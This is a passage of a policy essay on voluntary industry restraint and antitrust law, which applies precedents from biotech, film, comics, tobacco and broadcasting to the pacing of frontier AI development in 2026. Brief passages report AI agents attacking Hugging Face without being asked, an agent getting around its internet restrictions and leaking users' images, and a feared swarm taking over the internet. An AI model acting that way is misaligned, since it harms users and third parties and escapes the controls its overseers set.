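These results are compatible with those of Maxwell and colleagues. A threatened law would bind members and non-members of a voluntary programme alike, so it can push the whole industry to improve without making members any better than the rest. Boston College's *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation* also reports that voluntary commitments had little effect on emissions, while the threat of regulation had a significant one.

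King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American utilities inspect each other's reactors. The institute has fewer members and the backing of a government regulator. It had twice shown its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Sharing findings in this way directs the threat of government action at one operator instead of the whole industry, which largely solves the free-rider problem.

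### The gene-splicing bills of 1977 and 1978

Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977. The main ones would have extended NIH's guidelines to companies. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a separate national commission to regulate the work, while Representative Paul Rogers preferred to leave it to the health department. Many scientists who had accepted the guidelines disliked both ideas, especially the prospect of a new regulator and different rules in every city.

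Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and the evidence increasingly supported their case. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become able to cause an epidemic. The same month, more than 100 scientists signed a letter warning against legislation at the annual conference where scientists had raised the alarm in 1973. Stanley Cohen then circulated experiments suggesting that bacteria could join DNA from different species on their own. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill that September. A milder House bill got through committee in 1978 but never reached a floor vote.

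Good behaviour by scientists was at most part of the reason the bills failed. The San Francisco plasmid breach became public in the same month that Kennedy gave up on his bill, and did not revive it. Legislators had mainly become less worried about the hazard, and had disagreed about who should regulate it. In the inequality, p fell for reasons that had little to do with whether scientists kept the rules.

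The guidelines nevertheless survived, even among companies, after the threat of legislation faded, because NIH still controlled the grants and complying became less burdensome over the same period.

### Film and comic book codes

Hollywood's studios founded a trade association in 1922 and hired Will Hays, a former postmaster general, to run it. They faced scandals and a wave of state censorship bills, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 1915 that films were not protected speech. The studios adopted a moral code in 1930 but enforced it weakly. A studio that disliked a decision could appeal to a panel of producers from other studios, who might later want the same favour for their own films.

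In 1934 Catholic organisers threatened a mass boycott, and federal regulation looked possible. In response, the film studios' association set up an office to approve every film before release, with a $25,000 fine for members that ignored it. The big studios controlled most of the best cinemas and would not show a film there without the office's seal. The threat of a law and a boycott persuaded the studios to accept the code, and their control of the cinemas made it unprofitable to break it afterwards.

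Hollywood's production code later lost both supports. An antitrust ruling in 1948 led the studios to sell their cinemas, and in 1952 the Supreme Court extended free speech protection to films. The next year United Artists released *The Moon Is Blue*, a mild sex comedy, without the code's seal of approval, and it made money. The industry replaced the code with age ratings in 1968.

Comic book publishers faced Senate hearings on juvenile delinquency in 1954, and within months most had adopted a code so strict it banned the words "horror" and "terror" from titles. Few publishers had adopted an earlier code, introduced in 1948. The new one worked because wholesalers refused to carry most comics without its seal. EC Comics lost its best-known line of business under the code, while publishers of tamer comics lost little. Dell, the largest publisher, never joined, but its wholesome titles gave nobody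 a reason to complain. The Senate subcommittee decided in 1955 to leave the matter to the industry.

The comics code lasted until 2011, long after any serious prospect of a federal law. It lost most of its force when specialist shops began selling comics without the seal. In both industries, distributors kept a code going after the original threat had weakened, and publishers and studios could ignore it once they had another way to reach customers.

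### When cigarette makers came to prefer a law

In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that stations carrying cigarette commercials must give substantial time to the case against smoking. Broadcasters had to run these messages free of charge. In February 1969 the commission proposed banning the commercials, and that July broadcasters offered to phase them out by 1973.

Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee that cigarette companies would stop advertising on radio and television by September 1970 if Congress protected them from antitrust charges for acting together. Congress instead passed a law banning the advertisements, which President Nixon signed in April 1970. The ban took effect on 2 January 1971.

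The cigarette companies had several reasons to want to stop advertising on air. A company that stopped alone would have lost smokers to its rivals, but a law would stop them all at once and save each the expense of matching the others' advertising. It would also end the stations' obligation to broadcast messages against smoking, and those messages did become much rarer after the ban. The same law barred states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds. Smoking per adult had fallen in the late 1960s and rose slightly for a couple of years after the ban, although advertising was only one of many influences on it.

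In this case L had fallen below the cost of going off the air alone, and was possibly negative, so a law was no longer much of a threat. An industry may therefore support a law because its members want to restrain each other, because the law will spare them something worse, or, as with the cigarette makers, for both reasons.

### When the threat fades

The threat of legislation can fade when an election changes the legislature, the danger looks smaller, or courts limit what the government may do. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not authorized the Environmental Protection Agency to use some of the mandatory tools in its plan to cut power plants' greenhouse gas emissions. *Voluntary Regulation* (Inaraja Vera, 2025) describes policymakers' increasing reliance on persuasion. An agency that turns to persuasion because it has lost the power to impose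 rules has also lost much of its ability to threaten companies with them.

Many voluntary programmes may begin with only a weak threat of legislation (a low p). Resources (2007), a policy magazine, observed that governments mostly used such programmes for pollutants they had not yet regulated and might struggle to get the legal authority to regulate. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) likewise argues that the programmes may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax. If so, the poor results of many voluntary programmes are weak evidence of what a serious threat could achieve.

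A fading threat of legislation matters less when firms cannot reverse their restraint. Maxwell and colleagues assume that firms cannot, because they have built cleaner factories or signed away the right to pollute, and so the restraint outlasts the bill that prompted it. A promise not to run an experiment or air a commercial is much easier to withdraw, so its supporters need the threat to last as long as the danger does.

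### Restraint that forestalls a law

Even a credible threat of legislation may produce restraint meant mainly to remove the threat. Companies do just enough to satisfy the public, lawmakers lose interest, and a stronger law never passes. Maxwell and colleagues quote the environmental campaigner Brent Blackwelder, who complained that companies had designed some of their green programmes for this purpose. They also write that Union Carbide had used its membership in Responsible Care as a reason to refuse stricter practices.

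Maxwell and colleagues think that forestalling a law can leave everyone better off. Citizens have to spend time and money to organise, learn the facts and lobby, and the law they get may be weaker than they wanted. Companies can therefore offer somewhat less restraint than the law would require and still leave citizens better off than if they had fought for it. Citizens would refuse the offer if they could do better by fighting. On this view, making political action too easy can backfire, because companies that expect a law anyway will stop offering voluntary restraint.

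Fleckinger and Glachant reach a more pessimistic conclusion by adding a regulator who has to work to get a law passed and would rather negotiate. In the earlier bargaining example, suppose the regulator's effort costs 100p², where p is the chance of a law. The regulator then aims for a 50 percent chance and can bargain for a cut of up to 7.1 units. If the firm first voluntarily cuts 2 units, the regulator has less to gain from a law and aims for only a 32 percent chance. The most it can now negotiate is 5.9 units. By spending 4 on the early cut, the firm has reduced the most it could have to pay from 50 to about 35.

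In their model, self-regulation improves welfare if the only alternative is a law, and reduces it if the regulator settles for a negotiated deal. The hopeful view therefore seems right when citizens can see what companies have done and can still go to the legislature if it isn't enough. The toxic release reports gave Americans some of that ability. The sceptical view is more convincing when outsiders have to take the companies' word, as they did with Responsible Care, or when a small early concession stops work on a bill.

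Maxwell and colleagues also want antitrust authorities to let industries coordinate voluntary cuts in pollution. Firms acting separately tend to free-ride, so they will forestall a law in fewer cases than firms that can agree on a common level of restraint. The cigarette makers had asked Congress for this kind of permission in 1969.

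## When competition law forbids agreeing to hold back

The cigarette makers asked Congress for protection because rivals that agree to do less may be breaking competition law (called antitrust law in the United States), even if their purpose is safety. Some features that help a moratorium last also weaken its legal position. Wide membership gives the group more market power, and monitoring and penalties are evidence that the members had an agreement.

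The main American statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, so the parties may not try to justify them. They judge others under the "rule of reason", asking whether the agreement promotes or suppresses competition. Agreements to limit production usually fall under the per se rule because scarcity tends to raise prices. Serious violations are crimes, and customers who overpaid can sue for three times their losses.

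### The engineers' ban on bidding

The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics barred members from competing on price. They could discuss fees only after the client had made an initial choice of engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would lead to inferior work and endanger the public.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court called the society's safety argument for banning competitive bidding "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that nobody can defend a restraint on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable. The trial court had struck down the ban without finding out whether bidding made engineering more dangerous, and the Supreme Court agreed that it did not need to.

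The decision barred the society from even publishing an opinion that competitive bidding was unethical, and the society's free speech objection failed. But the decision did not force anyone to bid. Quinn (1980) told fellow engineers in *The United States Supreme Court Decision* that the society just could not stop members who wanted to.

The usual argument for a moratorium is that competition pushes careful companies into taking risks. A court that follows the ruling will not consider that argument, however good the evidence. Companies can still argue that a joint rule helps competition, perhaps by letting customers trust a product whose safety they cannot judge. The justices accepted that ethical rules sometimes help competition, and left the society free to propose a narrower rule against deceptively low bids.

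### The broadcasters' limits on commercials

The broadcasters' code that kept liquor off television also limited advertising in general. Network affiliates could show up to nine and a half minutes of commercials per hour in prime time and interrupt a programme up to four times. A commercial shorter than a minute could promote only one product. By 1978 more than 65 percent of commercial television stations subscribed to the code, and they accounted for about 85 percent of viewing.

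The Justice Department sued in 1979. In *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters* (1982), district judge Harold Greene found only the one-product rule illegal per se. The rule forced a company with two products to buy a full minute of airtime, which raised the price of advertising and hurt small businesses most. He wanted a trial on the other limits because the scarcity of frequencies and the stations' duty to serve the public might have restricted commercials anyway.

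Greene rejected the defence that the code was voluntary. The association monitored stations and could suspend violators, and one of its officials had said the power to threaten expulsion had "its own inhibiting value". Greene doubted that a code without penalties would have fared better under competition law, since cartels are almost always voluntary in the sense that no court will make a member keep its promise.

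The broadcasters also argued that viewers benefited from fewer commercials. Greene followed the engineers' case and held that this would not matter even if it were true. The Federal Communications Commission had written in 1974 that the limits for children's programmes were comparable to rules it would have considered imposing itself. Greene left it to the trial to decide how much weight that approval should carry, but held that only Congress could grant immunity.

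The association settled before trial without admitting wrongdoing, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia entered the settlement in November 1982 as a *Final Judgment* (1982). NZPA's *U.S. removes restriction on adverts* reported that broadcasting officials thought the remaining restrictions might go too, including those on content. The association soon abandoned the rest of its code, including the liquor rule, which the government had not challenged.

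### The carmakers' smog agreement

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing devices to reduce air pollution and to install them only on a common date. The companies had agreed in 1955 to share their patents on these devices without charge, which they presented as cooperation for public health.

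In 1964 the carmakers told California they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. California then approved devices made by outside suppliers, and the carmakers found they could fit their own to the 1966 models.

The companies settled in October 1969 without a trial or an admission, so no court ruled on whether they had broken the law. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls, restricted their exchange of confidential information about the technology, and required them to license their patents for free.

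The carmakers allegedly held back a safety technology, whereas a moratorium on a dangerous activity is meant to give safety work time to catch up. But the case helps explain why competition authorities are suspicious of joint safety programmes. If a company shares its research with every rival, it is less likely to fall behind them by doing too little.

### The European approach

The European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its treaty specifically mentions those that limit "technical development". But an agreement can still be lawful if it brings benefits such as technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. European authorities can therefore consider some benefits that Greene had to ignore.

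In 1999, the European Commission cleared an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop making and importing their least energy-efficient models. The makers supplied more than 90 percent of the European market. The Commission found that the agreement restricted competition by reducing choice and removing some of the cheaper machines. But buyers would soon recover the higher price through lower electricity bills, and the Commission estimated the environmental benefits at more than seven times the extra purchase cost. The makers could still compete on price and performance and sell as many efficient machines as they liked.

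In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing to limit competition in cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler had taken part too, but avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. Diesel cars can inject a fluid called AdBlue that breaks down nitrogen oxides, and a larger tank lets them use more of it between refills. Between 2009 and 2014, the companies agreed on tank sizes and refill distances, and assured each other that none would clean exhaust better than the law required. It was the first time the Commission had treated collusion over technical development alone as a cartel. The Commission did not accuse the companies in this case of breaking emissions limits.

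The carmakers had also cooperated on a standard filler opening for the tanks and on software for measuring out the fluid. The Commission told them this work raised no concerns.

Guidelines from 2023 explain how companies can agree on sustainability standards. The process must be open to all interested competitors, members must be free to exceed the standard, and they may exchange only the sensitive information it requires. The standard must also either avoid a significant rise in price or loss of quality, or involve companies with no more than 20 percent of the market. An agreement that meets these conditions is unlikely to cause legal trouble. The guidelines define sustainability broadly enough to include human rights, so AI developers could argue that safety qualifies, but nobody has tested this. The largest developers together hold more than 20 percent of the market, so they would have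 to show that a pause does not significantly reduce quality, and they would struggle to do so while withholding better models.

### Four kinds of restraint

American and European law accept different justifications, but they distinguish between kinds of conduct in similar ways. The examples in the table apply these distinctions to AI and are not rulings.

| Conduct | Usual legal position | Possible AI example |
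|---|---|---|
| One company holds back by its own choice | Generally lawful, because there is no agreement | A developer delays its own model |
| Rivals adopt a shared standard | Depends on its effects; safer if open and if members may exceed it | Developers agree on tests to run before release |
| Rivals exchange information | Depends on what they share and why | Reporting a security flaw is safer than sharing release plans |
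| Rivals limit output or development | Most likely to be illegal | Developers cap the size of their training runs |

An agreement's form does not settle which row it belongs in. Greene cited a 1965 case in which macaroni makers had agreed on a standard recipe that reduced their demand for durum wheat and so lowered its price. The court held the agreement illegal per se. A safety standard that no new model could pass for a year would also limit development. The standard would be easier to defend if each developer could release a model as soon as it passed.

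Companies can also reach an agreement without signing anything. American courts do not infer one merely because rivals behave alike, but they may if other evidence suggests that the rivals made commitments to each other. European law also covers looser coordination, and a single exchange of information about future plans may be enough. A company that announces it will slow down if its rivals do therefore takes a greater legal risk than one that simply slows down, but the conditional promise would also do more to solve the collective-action problem.

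### Exemptions, guidance and orders

A statute offers the firmest protection. The 1982 case had made broadcasters wary of joint rules, so Congress passed a law for them in 1990. For three years, it let them discuss and adopt voluntary guidelines on television violence, provided they did not boycott anyone. Lawfare, a legal publication, suggests modelling an AI law on the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. A law based on either precedent could protect conversations about hazards, but one modelled on the cybersecurity exemption would not necessarily protect an agreement to stop training.

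An older law on joint research guarantees that courts will judge registered research ventures under the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss. But it does not cover agreements that restrict the members' other research, except where necessary to protect confidential information. Developers could use the law to test models together, but it probably wouldn't cover an agreement not to build larger ones.

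Agency guidance is quicker to obtain but offers less protection. Guidelines from 2000 described "safety zones" for collaborations between competitors in the United States. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew them in December 2024, partly because they failed to address technologies such as AI, according to the American Action Forum. The Justice Department (2026) announced a joint inquiry into new guidance in February 2026, and comments were due by 24 April, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). A company can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. A favourable answer does not bind courts or stop customers from suing.

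The government can also pass a law requiring every developer to wait. Each can then comply without agreeing to anything with its rivals, and companies may generally lobby together for such a law. Official encouragement alone does not protect an agreement from competition law, as the broadcasters discovered. The Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, provides an exception. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies to meet a threat to national defence, and companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust suits. But the government has to want the agreement, so the act does not help companies whose government opposes a slowdown.

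### What authorities have said about AI

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) warned that fear of antitrust scrutiny might deter AI companies even from clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing. American officials have done little to remove that fear. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted a strong American AI industry but did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration".

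On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slower pace of AI development and asked for a narrow waiver for safety discussions. Three days later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because this could protect them from new competitors. Godoy (2026) notes in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he was giving a personal opinion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a similar reaction to requests for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

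Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them. According to the headline, the EU's antitrust chief believes competition itself reduces the danger, which is nearly the opposite of the argument for a joint pause. Yet Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the most advanced models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). She could support a slower pace set by law without accepting a private agreement between companies.

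European companies can no longer get the kind of clearance the washing-machine makers received. Constantin (2026) explains in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the Commission abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and companies now have to assess their own agreements. The Commission can still give informal guidance on new questions, but Constantin reported in September that nobody had asked it to clear safety talks between AI developers.

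An American court may have to consider the matter first. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely on the day of Amodei's essay, when leaders of the other three publicly supported him. They argue that a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs do not object to each company slowing down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

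On the public evidence, the claim of an agreement looks weak. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote only that "Dario is right", which is an opinion, not a promise. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match Anthropic in giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. That comes closer to a mutual commitment, but it concerns inspection and does not limit development. The subscribers would also have to show that a slowdown harmed them. Private messages between the companies or a later agreement with specific limits could change this assessment.

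No court has ruled on whether an agreement to slow AI development is illegal per se, or whether preventing a catastrophe could ever justify one. The engineers' case is a strong precedent against a safety defence, but the justices were considering ordinary building and design work, where the harm from a mistake is limited. A judge might be reluctant to apply the same reasoning to a risk that could destroy the market itself, but companies would be taking a serious gamble if they relied on that. Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is plausible for shared tests and hazard warnings, but much less so for a joint limit on how fast the companies may advance.

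## How far these conditions hold for commercial AI

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable of the day, began to slow some of their work in 2026. Each made its promises separately, which avoids most of the legal risk of a joint limit but leaves each free to change its mind. Like the distillers, they are few enough to coordinate. But a company that secretly went ahead would be much harder to catch than a distiller, and it might gain a lead that its rivals could never close.

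### From the 2023 letter to the White House accord

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. No leading developer agreed. Google said in May that it was training its next major model, Gemini, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company in July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not yet training a successor to GPT-4, but he had not promised to wait, so his statement is weak evidence of restraint.

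Anthropic went further that September with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards as its models became more capable and committed the company to pause training if the safeguards fell behind. There is no public record of a pause under that policy. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, promising to delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on.

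In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI then paused training for two weeks, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. The same summer, more than 1,100 people signed a letter about pacing that had circulated among staff at the leading companies. Pacing means deliberately slowing improvements in AI capabilities without halting development. According to The AI Daily Brief, the signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

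In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a more capable swarm with the same faults as OpenAI's might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, that developers in democratic countries coordinate on standards and limits, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first of these steps.

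Musk and Altman both endorsed the essay. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a post in which Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier". He also said the shift towards safety would have a cost but be worth it, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's AI company and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The accord does not require a pause or limit how fast anyone may advance. The companies had already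 adopted several of these practices, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), so the accord is shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

### The November announcements

On 30 November Amodei announced two restraints that affect development. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as an experiment. The company has also put off work on its next model.

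News reports differed on whether Anthropic had delayed that model's training or its release. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the passage, which shows that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend, and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capability work to projects such as alignment.

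OpenAI responded within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They suggested a ceiling that would rise as confidence in safety grew, but did not explain how to enforce it, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this had hurt its competitive position. TechCrunch noted that the pause followed a series of incidents, including one in which an agent got around restrictions on its internet access and leaked users' images. Neither company's statement bound Google, Meta or Musk's company.

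These pledges are days or weeks old and will not be tested until a company has to keep waiting while a rival pulls ahead.

### How many companies would have to agree

The distillers' association, with its handful of large companies, is the closest precedent in number of parties. The accord has six signatories, and one of them, Nvidia, matters mainly as a supplier. In the simple cartel model, a group this small can cooperate if its members are reasonably patient.

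A small group can still fail to agree on terms, as the coffee and oil producers did. In October The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had described to employees three proposals the industry had discussed. The article predicted that getting every frontier developer to accept the same one would be hard. The distillers' rule was simply not to advertise on the air. AI developers would have to decide whether to limit computing power, capability, training or the internal use of models, and each choice would hurt some of them more than others.

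### What six weeks of waiting costs

The gene splicers of 1974 postponed some experiments for a few months and kept their jobs and grants. AI developers are closer to the distillers of 1995, who were losing customers to brewers. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week pause would use up nearly half that lead, and 12 to 23 percent of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese developers.

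Six weeks is a long time in this industry, as Amodei says, but much of Anthropic's research continued during its pretraining delay because its researchers could go on improving existing models and preparing for the next one. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

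Investors did not seem to expect the delay to cost much. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, eleven days after it had raised $81 billion on the stock market, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A single day's price is weak evidence, since other news may have moved it, but it does not support the idea that shareholders will punish any company that slows down.

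Waiting also harms the public. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, many people would die because of a year's delay, and supporters of a slowdown have to show that it prevents something worse.

### When a lead compounds

AI differs most from the earlier cases in how much a head start might be worth. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that cheats keeps its lead because both firms then advance at the same speed. If a better AI model also speeds up its owner's research, the lead can grow even after the rival responds. A distiller that was first to advertise on air gained some customers, but the advertisements did not improve its whiskey.

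There is already some evidence that AI progress is accelerating. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. METR estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought AI itself was responsible for much of the gain.

The 14-day wait shows how the temptation could grow. Suppose research with a new model goes 1 + s times as fast as research with the old one. A company that waits 14 days works at the old speed in the meantime, and reaches every later milestone late by

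14 × s / (1 + s) days

| Speed of research with the new model | Delay caused by one 14-day wait |
|---|---|
| 10 percent faster | 1.3 days |
| 50 percent faster | 4.7 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days |
| Five times as fast | 11.2 days |

A company gives up little by waiting while each model is only a slightly better researcher than the last. It gives up much more when a new model would greatly speed up the work, which is also when rapid self-improvement is most dangerous. A record of keeping the promise when little was at stake would therefore be weak evidence that the company would keep it with such a model.

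Leads may compound less than this suggests. Research also needs computing power and experiments that take time, and rivals can hire away staff or copy published methods. The leading American companies are still within a few months of each other, so none has yet pulled far ahead. But a company that believes the next model will be decisive has reason to break a promise, even if that belief is wrong.

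### Whether anyone could see a breach

Model releases are public, as liquor commercials were, but training and internal use take place in private. The 14-day wait applies only to internal use. If a team at Anthropic used a new model on day five to design part of the next one, the work would look like ordinary research. The closest precedent is the San Francisco plasmid breach, which the published paper did not reveal.

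One LessWrong commenter questioned whether Anthropic's pause was real, suggesting that the company may have just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if the pause were a cover for racing ahead. That is plausible in a company whose staff care about the issue, but at least half a dozen scientists knew of He Jiankui's plans and kept quiet. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, *The New York Times* reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. People inside the company had seen the problem, but the public learned of it only after the harm.

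Measuring capability is difficult too. OpenAI has proposed basing limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from letting a model reason at length. OpenAI's published figures also came from its private code, so outsiders could not check them.

The most promising answer is embedded evaluators, who would work alongside a company's employees, as some bank supervisors do, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and OpenAI has promised to. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed shows that outsiders with this kind of access can learn things rivals would want to know. But evaluators in one company cannot see what happens in another, and a company that admits them voluntarily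 can send them away. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He regarded the slowdowns up to early September as ad hoc.

### Who would punish a company that went ahead

Gene splicers needed grants from NIH, and comic book publishers needed wholesalers. Frontier developers have no comparable funder or distributor with a reason to enforce restraint. Nvidia could in principle withhold chips from a company that broke a promise, but it would lose sales, and a joint refusal to supply a rival could violate competition law. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalty. The accord most resembles the distillers' code, whose review board could only urge members to comply.

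Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, relies on a milder pressure that he calls the "Race to the Top". Many people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This could work well for practices that recruits can see and care about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about how much it matters.

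Recruitment is too slow to stop a company that expects a decisive lead within months. Its rivals could respond by going at full speed too, but that would bring back the danger they wanted to avoid, just as resuming nuclear tests would for states.

### Chinese developers and open weights

Producers outside the tin agreement and the vitamin B6 cartel ruined both, and AI has more capable outsiders than most cartels faced. Chinese companies signed neither the accord nor any of the autumn pledges. Some developers also publish their models' weights, after which anyone with enough computing power can run the models or train them further, and no agreement can undo the release.

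The Executive Brief quotes Andrew B. Hall, a Stanford professor who has advised Meta and who doubted that a pause could work for Chinese companies or open-weight models. He thought developers might reach a narrower agreement to slow consumer releases while development continued. Such an agreement would be easy to verify, but it would not limit developers' internal use of models, which worries Amodei most.

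AI differs from tin in two ways. First, high tin prices paid for new mines in Brazil, whereas an American AI slowdown does not directly fund Chinese research, though it may send some customers to Chinese companies. Second, outsiders can catch up in AI by theft. A developer that slows down but guards its weights poorly may lose its lead, so Anthropic's security work during its delay is part of what would make restraint possible. Amodei also backs three bills to hold back China's progress. Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The American and Chinese governments have also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but does not limit either country.

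### When the restraint would end

The 14-day wait has a clear end, but the end of the pretraining delay is less clear. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by January, and Anthropic alone will decide whether that progress is sufficient. The influenza researchers of 2012 also judged for themselves when they had met their aims, and many outsiders never accepted their judgment.

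There is no agreement on when pacing as a whole should end. OpenAI would raise its ceiling as confidence in safety grows. The AI Futures Project wants nobody to build existentially dangerous systems until people know "with high confidence" how to do it safely. Researchers can run experiments on alignment, so these conditions are easier to investigate than the "broad societal consensus" that scientists once required for embryo editing. But nobody has specified which results would be enough. The scientists who called for a pause in some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 had at least promised a meeting within months.

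Leaving the end of a moratorium vague has one advantage. If the companies had agreed on a date to resume, each would have reason to prepare for it in secret, as the Soviet Union did in 1961, and the best prepared would gain most.

### The prospect of a law

Broadcasters kept liquor off the air largely because they feared Congress. AI developers had less to fear in September 2026. Trump told reporters that the developers should police themselves, and the accord refers only vaguely to later laws or regulations. His adviser David Sacks had mocked Amodei in August for wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences.

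The threat of restrictions has grown since then. Lotz reports that calls for them are building as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift. A bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto, so the chance of a strict federal law in the next two years is probably modest. States have passed most of the existing AI rules, and Amodei opposes a federal law that would broadly prevent them from going further.

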